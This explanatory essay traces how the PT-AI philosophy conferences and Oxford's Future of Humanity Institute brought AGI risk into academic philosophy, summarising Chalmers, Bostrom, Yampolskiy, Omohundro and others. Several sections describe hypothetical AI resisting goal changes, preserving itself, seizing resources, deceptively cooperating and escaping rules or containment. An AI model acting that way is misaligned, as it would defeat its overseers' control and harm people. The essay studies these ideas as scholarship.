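# How the PT-AI conferences helped bring AGI risk into academic philosophy of AI

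## What was PT-AI, and where did AGI risk stand in philosophy before it?

"Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence" (PT-AI) is a series of academic conferences on the philosophical problems that artificial intelligence raises. Vincent C. Müller, a philosopher who then had posts at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki and the University of Oxford, founded the series and held the first meeting on the Anatolia campus on 3 and 4 October 2011. He wrote on the meeting's web page, PT-AI (2011), that the field's agenda for the coming years was "in the air" and that the conference would "try to set that agenda and to gather many of the key players".

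Müller wrote that the joint effort "must centrally involve AI researchers", and three of the meeting's four academic sponsors were societies for AI or computing: the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, and the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence. The fourth, the International Association of Philosophy and Computing, was the only academic sponsor Müller could name when he sent out the call for papers, Logic List's *PT-AI 2011* (2011), earlier that year. Two weeks after the meeting, Müller (2011) wrote in *Report for "The Reasoner"* that there had been 52 speakers and that a third of the participants had come from outside Europe.

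Five more meetings have followed, the latest in Amsterdam. The Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *6th Conference on "Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence" (PhAI 2025)* (2025) lists them all and where the papers appeared.

| Year | Place | Dates | Where the papers appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Thessaloniki | 3–4 October | The journal *Minds and Machines*; a Springer volume in the SAPERE series |
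| 2013 | Oxford | 21–22 September | Synthese Library (Springer) |
| 2017 | Leeds | 4–5 November | SAPERE series |
| 2021 | Gothenburg and online | 27–28 September | SAPERE series |
| 2023 | Erlangen | 15–16 December | Synthese Library |
| 2025 | Amsterdam | 23–24 October | The journal *Philosophy of AI* |

The conference dropped "Theory" from its title in 2023 and became "Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence". The organisers accepted 18% of that year's 181 submissions, according to the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *Philosophy of AI Conference (PhAI 2023)* (2023).

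The advertised themes also changed. Müller's 2011 call has nothing about machines that surpass people. For Oxford he added "super-intelligence" to the list of themes in PT-AI (2013). For Leeds he listed both "Superintelligence & singularity" and "Risk to humanity & AI safety" in PT-AI's *General Information* (2017), and he kept both for Gothenburg in PT-AI's *General Information* (2021).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can, rather than one narrow task such as playing chess. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. AGI risk is the possibility that AGI or superintelligence does humanity grave harm, up to extinction or permanent loss of control. People use "singularity" loosely for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change accelerates,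 and many academics came to avoid the word.

### What philosophers of AI argued about around 2010

For decades, the field had centred on whether AI is possible at all, usually in the form "Can machines think?" The question rested on a classical theory of the mind, which Müller (2012) summarises in *Introduction* as the view that cognition is computation over representations. On this view, thinking means manipulating internal symbols according to rules, and any suitable computer could do the same. If that is right, building an intelligent program and explaining human intelligence are nearly the same task. Much of the philosophy of AI consisted of attacks on this theory and defences of it.

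John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the most famous attack. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook for matching incoming Chinese characters to outgoing ones. The rules are so good that people outside think a native speaker is answering, but the person still understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this person does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He did not object to "weak" AI, in which the computer is only "a very powerful tool" for studying the mind (quoted in Müller, *Philosophy of AI*).

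From 1972 on, Hubert Dreyfus argued that human know-how does not consist in applying rules to stored facts. An experienced driver sees what the traffic calls for, thanks to skills that come from having a body and living in a world. Dreyfus expected programs made of explicit rules to stall because they lacked such skills. His disagreement with AI differed from Searle's in a way that matters for AGI risk. Dreyfus predicted that the machines of his day would fail to do what people do, while Searle could concede that a machine might one day do all of it and deny only that it understood.

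By 2010 many philosophers and cognitive scientists had given up the classical view, or at least stopped taking it for granted, and were arguing over what should replace it. Some looked to embodiment, the idea that an agent's physical form and its interaction with its surroundings explain much of what was once attributed to inner symbols. Others defended computation or tried to combine the two. In his 2011 report Müller divided the field into people who ask which mental properties intelligence requires and whether a machine could have them, and people who set that question aside and simply want machines to behave more intelligently. He wrote that most of the discussion in Thessaloniki was of the first kind. The invited speakers stayed on for a symposium about the field's agenda. The topics suggested in PT-AI's *Workshops* (2011) were computation, representation, embodiment, the frame problem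 (how a reasoner can tell which facts an action leaves unchanged), ethics and consciousness. The list ended with "etc. etc." and did not mention superintelligence.

Philosophers had several reasons to pay so little attention to the future effects of AI. Asking what a program might do to the world doesn't help a philosopher determine whether it understands Chinese. A philosopher who agrees with Dreyfus that current methods will not deliver a technology has little reason to worry about its consequences. The philosopher David Chalmers, in the article described below, observed that discussion of machines surpassing humans had gone on mostly in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. He suggested that the subject's speculative flavour had perhaps put academics off.

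### The academic work that already existed

Some academic work on AGI did predate PT-AI. The oldest piece, the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), appeared in the scholarly annual *Advances in Computers* nearly half a century earlier. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed any human in every such activity could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". In the same sentence Good addressed the risk, adding the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Philosophers who quote the passage often leave this condition out.

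Few academics took up the argument. Chalmers names the exceptions he knew of in a footnote: the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988 and 1998), the economist Robin Hanson (2008), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998 and 2003). Hofstadter also ran symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. Bostrom had also written a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The AI researcher Shanahan (2012) cites that paper in *Satori Before Singularity* as his reference for an out-of-control AI that grabs resources. Bostrom had been publishing on superintelligence for thirteen years when he went to Thessaloniki as an invited speaker.

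Mainstream philosophers could hardly miss *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010). Chalmers was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind, and he wrote the article after an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. He also gave talks on the material, including one in Oxford on 10 May 2010 (Oxford Martin School, *Lecture*, 2010), seventeen months before the first PT-AI meeting.

Chalmers takes "singularity" in a narrow sense, as Good's intelligence explosion, and turns Good's reasoning into premises that an opponent has to accept or reject:

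1. Human-level AI will exist within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human ("AI+").
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse ("AI++", or superintelligence).

Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further ones, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. He moves from AI to AI+ by assuming that whatever method produces human-level AI can be improved a little further. The last step, which comes from Good, needs the stronger assumption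 that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is probably the part of the argument most open to objection. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander replied that the returns might diminish instead.

The article mattered to philosophers of AI because it showed that someone could accept the old objections from Dreyfus and Searle and still have reason to worry about superintelligence. Chalmers points out that the argument doesn't require a classical, rule-following computer, so its conclusion would stand even if Dreyfus were right about symbols. Against Searle, he stipulates that "intelligence" refers to behaviour. A system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

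Chalmers lists possible dangers of AI, including "an end to the human race" and "an arms race of warring machines". He then asks how people might design AI so that things go well. One option is to confine it to a virtual world. Another is to give it suitable values. He contrasts a Humean view, on which a system's values are largely independent of its intelligence, with a Kantian one, on which reason itself can revise them. The Humean view closely resembles the claim Bostrom published through PT-AI in 2012, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A version of that idea was already in print in 2010, which limits the credit due to PT-AI.

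Uziel Awret recalls in *Introduction* (2012) that at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, he and Chalmers agreed that Chalmers's paper would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The journal published the paper in 2010, and Awret edited the special issue of replies, which grew to two, both published in 2012. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers tallies the 26 contributions. About four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. Nine of the contributors were academic philosophers, an audience Chalmers had hoped to reach and to some extent did.

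By Chalmers's own sorting, only three articles dealt mainly with how to steer a singularity towards a good outcome, and they came from two AI researchers (Ben Goertzel and Roman Yampolskiy) and an economist (Hanson). None of the nine philosophers made that their main subject. They brought their existing interests in mind and identity to the singularity, writing about consciousness and whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer. They also wrote about whether a singularity would happen at all, and in one case about theology. Bostrom, writing with Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, discussed what human evolution implies about the difficulty of building AI. Shanahan agreed that an AI posing an existential risk would be "serious cause for concern" and then turned to whether a superhuman mind might escape the metaphysical puzzles that trouble human ones.

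A third, overlapping project was the volume *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. It published peer-reviewed essays on the intelligence explosion and related ideas alongside critical responses, and included a part devoted to sceptics. James Moor, a Dartmouth philosopher known for his work on computer ethics, also gave a keynote at the first PT-AI meeting. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, reviewing the book in March 2013, wrote that the singularity had "finally" become an acceptable topic. Hutter was not neutral, since he had already defended the idea in reply to Chalmers, and his review appears on the book's own promotional site. But Müller had already seen "a move towards respectability" in October 2011, and by 2012 he was calling the notion "now acceptable".

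Several people took part in more than one of the three projects. Bostrom and Yampolskiy contributed to the replies to Chalmers and spoke at PT-AI in 2011. Daniel Dennett and Murray Shanahan published replies in 2012 and gave keynotes at PT-AI in 2013. Selmer Bringsjord contributed to the replies and to both PT-AI meetings. The projects shared so many people and came so close together that the mere presence of AGI risk at PT-AI is little evidence of what the series changed.

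PT-AI may have had influence in several ways. It may have been a venue where arguments about superintelligence were presented and published alongside traditional philosophy of mind, which can be checked in the programmes and tables of contents. It may have produced new arguments, which would have to be absent from Good, Bostrom's earlier papers and Chalmers. It may have drawn in philosophers who had not already taken up the subject elsewhere, which rules out Dennett and Shanahan. Finally, it may have led to later work on AGI risk, which is the most important kind of influence and the hardest to show. If philosophers wrote more about AGI risk after 2013, they may have been responding to Chalmers, to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, or to improvements in AI itself. To credit PT-AI, one would want to find them citing its papers or saying that they first met the problem there.

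## What did the 2011 and 2013 meetings say and publish about superintelligence?

About a tenth of the talks in Thessaloniki concerned machines that match or surpass people. PT-AI's *Program* (2011) lists three keynotes, ten invited talks and 39 section talks. That makes 52, the figure Müller gave for speakers, though strictly it is the number of talks, since Roman Yampolskiy and Joscha Bach each gave two. Five of the 52 belong to the topic:

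- Nick Bostrom, "Superintelligence: The Control Problem" (an invited talk)
- Roman Yampolskiy, "What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?"
- Roman Yampolskiy, "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics is a Wrong Approach"
- Stuart Armstrong, "Thinking inside the box: using and controlling a dangerous Oracle AI"
- Anders Sandberg, "Feasibility of whole brain emulation"

Sandberg is a borderline case. He asked whether people could copy a human brain into software accurately enough for the copy to work, and he mentioned the effects on society mainly as a reason to study the question.

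Bostrom spoke at the same time as Matthias Scheutz, who discussed how to tell whether an artificial system has a mind. Earlier that day, Armstrong had spoken after Yampolskiy in a session that Sandberg chaired. Only the keynotes had no other talks scheduled at the same time. Hubert Dreyfus spoke on whether AI was making progress, Rolf Pfeifer on embodiment and James Moor on robot ethics.

Other speakers mentioned the long-term future only briefly. David Davenport, a computer scientist, wrote in his abstract that AI still faced two challenges, "doing it and, having done it, living with the consequences". He called killing machines and robot revolts "science fiction favourites" and put off discussing the subtler social effects because "first we have to show how AI is doable".

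The topic got no more attention in Oxford, even though Müller had added "super-intelligence" to the themes. PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) lists 42 talks (eight keynotes and 34 section talks), and three of them were plainly about the future of AI. All three fell between noon and lunch on the second day. Müller presented a survey of expert opinion he had carried out with Bostrom. Miles Brundage spoke on "responsible innovation", the idea that researchers should think about the social effects of their work as they do it. In the other room, Robin Zebrowski gave a talk called "The Machine Uprising Has Been Delayed (Again)". She challenged AI with extended mind theories, which hold that a person's tools and surroundings can be part of the mind.

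No keynote had superintelligence in its title. Stuart Russell, who later became one of the best-known AI researchers to warn about losing control of AI, spoke on "Rationality and Intelligence".

### Bostrom's two theses

Superintelligence was a much larger part of the special issue that followed the Thessaloniki meeting than of the meeting itself. Müller chose five papers by invited speakers for the issue, which appeared in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines* (volume 22, issue 2, May 2012). Two of them, by Bostrom and Dreyfus, dealt with machines that surpass people. The other three were about computation, the structure of thought and conscious feeling.

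Bostrom's talk was about the control problem, which is how people could keep a superintelligence from acting against their interests. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) deals with the prior question of what goals such a machine might have. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent can have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a "final goal" is something an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an AI could be far more intelligent than any human and care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

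The words "more or less" cover a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold complicated goals. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also limits the thesis to what is possible in principle, so engineers who knew how to build a superintelligence might still find it hard to give it the goal they had in mind.

Bostrom answers the obvious philosophical objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is good and want to do it. David Hume would have rejected this objection, since he held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but argues that he doesn't need it. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

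Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers the man irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side on that, but says the man could still be brilliant at planning. In the same way, there might be objective moral truths that a fully rational being would grasp and obey, but a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

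This defence depends on the narrow definition of intelligence. If a philosopher insists that real intelligence includes moral insight, the worry still applies to machines that are powerful planners but not "really" intelligent. Bostrom chose the narrow sense because it matters most for predicting what a system will do.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis offers a partial way to predict what a superintelligence would do, even if final goals can vary widely. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such goals and qualifies each one.

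| Intermediate goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When an agent might not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can go on working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping its final goals unchanged) | Its future self will work for today's goal only if it still has that goal | It may change a goal so that others will trust it in a deal |
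| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Learning takes time and effort, and others may offer good advice |
| Technological perfection | Better tools get more out of the same materials | A tool may cost more to develop and learn than it is worth |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project | Expansion may be expensive, or rivals may already hold the resources |

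Bostrom credits the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's best example is in a footnote. Suppose an AI has the modest goal of making 32 paperclips and always takes the action with the highest expected value. After making them, it still can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. Bostrom gives no figures, but suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the AI is 99% sure it has succeeded. Stopping then has an expected value of 0.99. If another inspection, with repairs where needed, would raise the chance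 of success to 99.9%, continuing has an expected value of 0.999. The inspection after that might add only 0.0009, but that is still a gain, so the AI keeps testing and keeps acquiring resources to test with.

Bostrom says his example works only if continuing to test has no relevant cost and no other action is worth more. The AI would eventually stop if testing used up something it valued, or if its designers had built it to settle for "probably done". The example refutes the idea that a small goal guarantees small effects, but it doesn't show how common such agents would be.

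Bostrom's conclusion about danger is fairly limited. He says people "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would be benevolent or wise, or that one built to calculate the decimals of pi would not interfere with them. Such a machine would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. Humans might be among those threats, and they are certainly made of matter it could use. It might cooperate with people while doing so produced more decimals, and turn on them once it no longer did.

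It doesn't follow that anyone will build such a machine, or that a superintelligence can't have good values, a possibility Bostrom expressly leaves open. But he adds that a machine that cares only about pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. Much of the practical worry depends on that remark, because a dangerous agent can be possible without being likely. He supports it only briefly, by contrasting the simplicity of such goals with the complexity of human values.

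Claudius Gros, a physicist who also spoke in Thessaloniki, doubted that advanced AI would look like this. He pointed out that maximising a fixed measure of success works well for narrow tasks such as chess, but he doubted that anyone could write down such a measure for a universal intelligence, or that the machine could compute with it in real time. He thought advanced AI would more likely need something like emotions to choose among its goals. If he is right, the single-minded paperclip maker is a poor model of the machines people will build. Bostrom could still reply that an AI with emotions needn't have human ones.

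### Dreyfus and the first step fallacy

Dreyfus's paper in the same issue is a history of what he calls first step fallacies, a term he takes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit the fallacy when they take an early success as evidence that the remaining steps are of the same kind and will succeed too. For example, someone who has climbed a hill has no reason to think they will reach the sky if they keep going. Dreyfus held that AI researchers in the 1960s had unknowingly turned a rationalist theory of the mind into a research programme, and committed this fallacy when they took limited early results as a sign that the programme would work.

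This is a good point about evidence. But Dreyfus also concluded that there was no reason to think AI was making progress, or even that it was possible. The fallacy alone can't establish that, because a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it is bad. To support this stronger claim, he needed his older view that human intelligence depends on bodily skills that rules cannot capture.

He then turned to the singularity, which he regarded as a meeting of religion and technology. He wrote that hard-headed materialists long to turn their bodies into information and live for ever. He suggested that people might instead face up to being embodied and mortal, and perhaps even enjoy it.

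Müller's introduction mentions Bostrom and Dreyfus together as the two contributors for whom the singularity was central, but their papers barely overlap. Dreyfus attacked a hope of immortality, while Bostrom described a danger that would exist even if nobody ever uploaded a mind. Bostrom could easily reply that his two theses concern possible agents and what they would have reason to do. Neither thesis depends on a date or on the progress of AI, so both could be true even if the technology were five hundred years away. Dreyfus could answer that the theses would then give nobody a reason to worry now. They support a practical warning only with the added premise that people may well build such an agent, which Dreyfus denied.

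Sandberg's talk came closer to answering him. Sandberg wrote that one attraction of brain emulation is its well-defined goal, whereas many other approaches to AI have no clear measure of how far they are from success. Researchers can at least ask which parts of a brain they can scan and simulate. But he warned that extrapolations of technology are untrustworthy, and that emulation would be in serious doubt if researchers discovered that the brain has no scale below which its fine detail averages out.

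*AI prediction case study 2*, which reviews Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI, concludes that the computer scientists of the day should at least have accepted that he might be partly right and watched for further cycles of excitement and stalling. His warning about extrapolation has held up better than his denial that AI was making progress.

### Yampolskiy's case for safety engineering

The second day of the Thessaloniki meeting brought a more direct disagreement than the one between Dreyfus and Bostrom. It concerned machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into machines. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy called attempts to let machines make ethical decisions, or to give them rights, misguided. He proposed instead a science of safety engineering to develop AI that can prove it is safe and that remains safe while it repeatedly improves its own intelligence.

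Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, make the case at greater length. They complain that most work on machine ethics merely argues over which human school of ethics to install, and that it considers machines of about human intelligence or below. A machine at the human level would probably not stay there for long. The familiar ways of getting people to behave would then fail:

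- **Rules.** No list of rules covers every situation, and a machine more intelligent than its makers could find a way round them. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics come from stories whose plots depend on the laws going wrong.
- **Moral knowledge.** A machine might predict perfectly what people would say about a moral question. It would have shown that it knows the answer, which is different from wanting to act on it.
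- **Law and trade.** The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live alongside robots that respected property rights. Yampolskiy and Fox reply that a vastly more powerful machine could escape punishment and would need nothing that people had to offer.
- **Moral growth.** A machine with the wrong goals would have reason to protect them from change. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he would foresee the killings.

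They conclude that the goals must be right from the start and survive every later improvement. They consider keeping the AI in sealed hardware only a stopgap, but they explain how people might use one safely in the meantime. For example, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, could ask the AI which to try first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years. The AI would have designed neither cure, and its answer would be too short to hide a message in.

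Yampolskiy and Fox don't resolve how to specify the human values that their proposal depends on. A proof that a machine will keep serving those values has to start from an exact statement of what they are, and writing that statement still requires philosophy. Yet they fault machine ethics for its endless argument about which values to use, and they describe human values as complex and inconsistent. Yampolskiy later became much more pessimistic, arguing in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

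Moor gave the closing keynote about three hours after Yampolskiy's talk and took nearly the opposite position. He wanted to begin with existing machines, while Yampolskiy thought that work on them would help little with the machines that mattered. Müller reports that Moor warned of a "last step fallacy", which is to argue that nobody should take the first steps towards robot ethics because fully responsible artificial agents may never exist. It was a counterpart to the fallacy Dreyfus had described the day before.

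Yampolskiy's other talk was mostly a survey of what people had already proposed, from banning fast processors to raising robots like children. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy 2012) begins with the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". A machine told to make all people happy might kill everyone, since no unhappy people would then remain, or it might surgically fix smiles on every face. On Bostrom's account there is no paradox, because the machine could understand perfectly well what people had meant by the order and still have a final goal that didn't include doing it.

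Armstrong gave a talk on whether an AI that could only answer questions would be safe. He developed it into a paper with Sandberg and Bostrom, which *Minds and Machines* published in a later 2012 issue.

### How Müller presented the topic, and what the books contain

In his October 2011 report, Müller wrote of "a move towards respectability". In his introduction to the special issue, which the journal received on 31 January 2012 and accepted in May, he wrote "now acceptable". He also gave the singularity a more prominent place there. He linked it to one of three directions AI might take, the revival of the "original dream of a universal intelligence", and asked whether AI had been "blind in limiting itself to human-level intelligence".

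Müller doesn't mention anything that happened in between to explain the stronger wording. Both times, his examples include Dreyfus, who had come to attack the idea. So "acceptable" seems to mean that philosophers would now argue about the idea at an academic conference, not that they had accepted it. Müller was also judging his own event, and he admitted in the report that "organizers see little of their own conferences".

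The section papers from Thessaloniki were published in a Springer book dated 2013. Müller (2012), in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, says that each passed blind review as a long abstract and then a second review as a full paper. Four of the 30 papers are on the topic. Sandberg's is in the part on cognition. Armstrong's "Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI" and both of Yampolskiy's are among the seven papers in the part on ethics and society. The four papers fill 52 of the book's 413 pages, according to the page numbers in *1st PT-AI 2011* on dblp, a computer science bibliography. That is about an eighth of the book, slightly more than the topic's share of the meeting.

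The Oxford papers took longer to publish. They appeared in 2016 as *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, a 570-page volume according to PT-AI (2013), which includes Müller and Bostrom's survey and Brundage's paper on responsible innovation. By then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had been out for two years, and many of the volume's readers would already have read about the subject there.

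## How was PT-AI tied to the Future of Humanity Institute and to AGI researchers?

Three of the five talks on superintelligence in Thessaloniki came from Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Bostrom had founded FHI at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including threats to its survival. Müller was also at Oxford, as a James Martin Fellow from 2011 to 2015, and used that title to sign his October 2011 report. When Müller (2013) advertised the second PT-AI meeting, he gave FHI's web address under his name.

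In 2011, PT-AI thanked two sponsors besides the academic societies: EUCog, a European network for research on cognitive systems that Müller coordinated, and Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. The Oxford programme was formally separate from FHI. It ran on a grant from the Oxford Martin School from 2011 to 2015 and studied synthetic biology and surveillance as well as machine superintelligence, according to the Oxford Martin School (*The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*).

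The Oxford programme that sponsored the first PT-AI meeting was, in effect, FHI. Bostrom was the founding director of both, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Nick Bostrom*. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts the programme's grant, worth £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, as FHI's second major round of funding. He adds that Müller joined the FHI team because of the programme, and credits him with much of the success of its AI conferences.

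FHI didn't control the meeting, though. Bostrom was one of 30 people on the programme committee and the only one from Oxford. FHI was more involved in 2013, when it hosted the conference. PT-AI gave Müller's affiliation as "University of Oxford (FHI)", and PhilEvents' *Philosophy & Theory of Artificial Intelligence* lists the institute and the philosophy department as hosts. Sandberg chaired the session in which Müller and Miles Brundage spoke about the future of AI, and Müller chaired the keynotes by Stuart Russell and Daniel Dennett. But FHI didn't use its position as host to make the future of AI the conference's main subject, and the topic remained a small part of the programme.

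FHI had also turned to AI before PT-AI existed, so it can't have got the topic from PT-AI. Sandberg recalls that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found the chapter on AI "getting out of hand". That chapter eventually became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011, nine months before PT-AI met in Thessaloniki, and attendees could read an early manuscript.

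PT-AI gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) an academic outlet. FHI's closing web page lists eight key papers on AI safety, and three of them were connected to PT-AI. Bostrom published "The Superintelligent Will" in the special issue that followed the first meeting, Armstrong presented the work on question-answering AI in Thessaloniki, and Müller presented the expert survey described below in Oxford.

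FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to FHI, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames the Faculty's bureaucracy, and recalls that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the University had approved it. He admits that his history of FHI is neither unbiased nor complete.

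### A joint meeting with the people trying to build AGI

FHI's main link to AGI researchers was a conference separate from PT-AI. The AGI community formed around the annual "Artificial General Intelligence" conference and pursued general AI as a direct technical aim. Most AI researchers at the time worked on specialised systems, but AGI researchers thought that existing approaches were in principle enough to reach human-level AI in the foreseeable future. FHI hosted their fifth meeting, AGI-12, in Oxford in December 2012, followed by "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI-Impacts) at St Anne's College on 10 and 11 December.

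Bostrom and Müller were the academic organisers, with support from Armstrong, Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord. The Singularity Institute offered a $1,000 prize for the best contribution on AGI safety, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence*. In one message to the AGI mailing list, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel advertised both conferences and promised a "rigorous discussion" of AGI's risks and benefits (Goertzel 2012).

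In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller (2014) thanked the AGI community for starting the connection. He wrote that about 150 people attended the main AGI meeting and that the vast majority also came to AGI-Impacts. Elsewhere, he and Bostrom give a total of 111 for the two events, only seven of whom came for AGI-Impacts alone. By either count, nearly everyone who heard the talks about risk was there because they were interested in building AGI. By contrast, most of PT-AI's audience did no technical work, and many were sceptical of large claims about AI.

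The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11. Nine papers, including one by a keynote speaker, appeared in a 2014 special issue that Müller edited for the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. He dropped "impacts" from the title because the submissions were mostly about risks. At least four of the nine had an author who also spoke at PT-AI in 2011 or 2013 (Armstrong, Brundage, Sandberg and Yampolskiy).

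The keynote speaker was Stephen Omohundro, whose "basic drives" Bostrom had developed into the instrumental convergence thesis. Omohundro argued that even an AI built only to win at chess could become a serious threat. More computing power and money would help it win more games, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. He proposed that engineers use formal methods to prove that such systems are safe.

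In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined Omohundro's original argument as one of five case studies. They judged it much better as a warning about what general AIs could do than as a claim about what such AIs would necessarily do. The distinction also matters for Bostrom's thesis, because designers can counteract a tendency through careful design, but if the behavior were unavoidable, that would be a reason not to build the machine.

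They also proposed testing predictions that extrapolate a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still hold. Robin Hanson, for example, had used the timing of past transformations, such as the rise of agriculture and industry, to predict when an AI revolution would come. But if Europe had lacked large coal reserves, the Industrial Revolution might have come much later, and the same method would have given a different date for AI. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does better because it's hard to think of a small change to history that would have broken it.

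Their most awkward result was that experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive looked much the same as non-experts'. Predictions from both groups varied widely and showed no sign of converging. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its day, but it was wildly wrong, and Dreyfus, an outsider, was far more accurate.

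Two other papers discussed whether ethics could make AI safe. Brundage argued that the nature of ethics itself seriously limits attempts to give an AI a machine ethics. This supports Yampolskiy's complaint in Thessaloniki, though Yampolskiy had mainly blamed the researchers.

The computational linguist András Kornai was more hopeful. He relied on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to freedom and well-being and, to be consistent, must grant the same right to every other agent. Kornai concluded that an artificial agent with enough rationality and autonomy would necessarily come to understand morality. This is the special issue's most direct challenge to the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom's earlier reply still applies, since a machine could understand morality without acting on it.

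### Müller's doubts

Müller ended his editorial for the special issue with two notes of caution, the first about the word "singularity". None of the nine papers used it for the future of AI, and only one of the 39 submissions had it in a title or subtitle. Müller thought the term was "pretty much discredited in academic circles", except in the debate around Chalmers's article, though two years earlier he had called the notion of the singularity "now acceptable". He associated the term with techno-optimism and with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for confident forecasts of superhuman AI, who he thought ignored the difficulties and risks. The Singularity Institute had already renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and by 2014 academics were discussing the subject under other names, such as "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion".

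Müller also doubted whether rigorous work on the risks was possible yet. Researchers didn't know what form general AI would take, when it would come or how quickly it would improve. Most proposals for controlling it assumed an agent with goals, but Dreyfus, Searle and later cognitive scientists had given reasons to think that AI was unlikely to develop into a full agent. He asked whether anything could have goals without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If not, people would have moral duties towards any machine with goals. A superintelligence that wasn't an agent might still be dangerous, but it was unclear what anyone could say about it. He feared that work on the topic would look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy".

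This is a serious objection to the way Bostrom and Omohundro framed the problem, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's example. A chess program without feelings could still cause harm by choosing whatever actions it calculates will win the most games. That requires only what Müller himself calls a mere "technical 'utility function'". The objection is stronger against the assumption that advanced AI in general will work this way.

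Müller still thought the research should continue. He wrote that a 3% chance of a plane crashing would be reason enough to get off, so even a small chance of human extinction justifies studying the risk. This is a fair argument for doing some research, which costs little compared with what is at stake. But it relies on a figure like 3%, and Müller had just explained why such a figure is so hard to produce.

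### The expert survey

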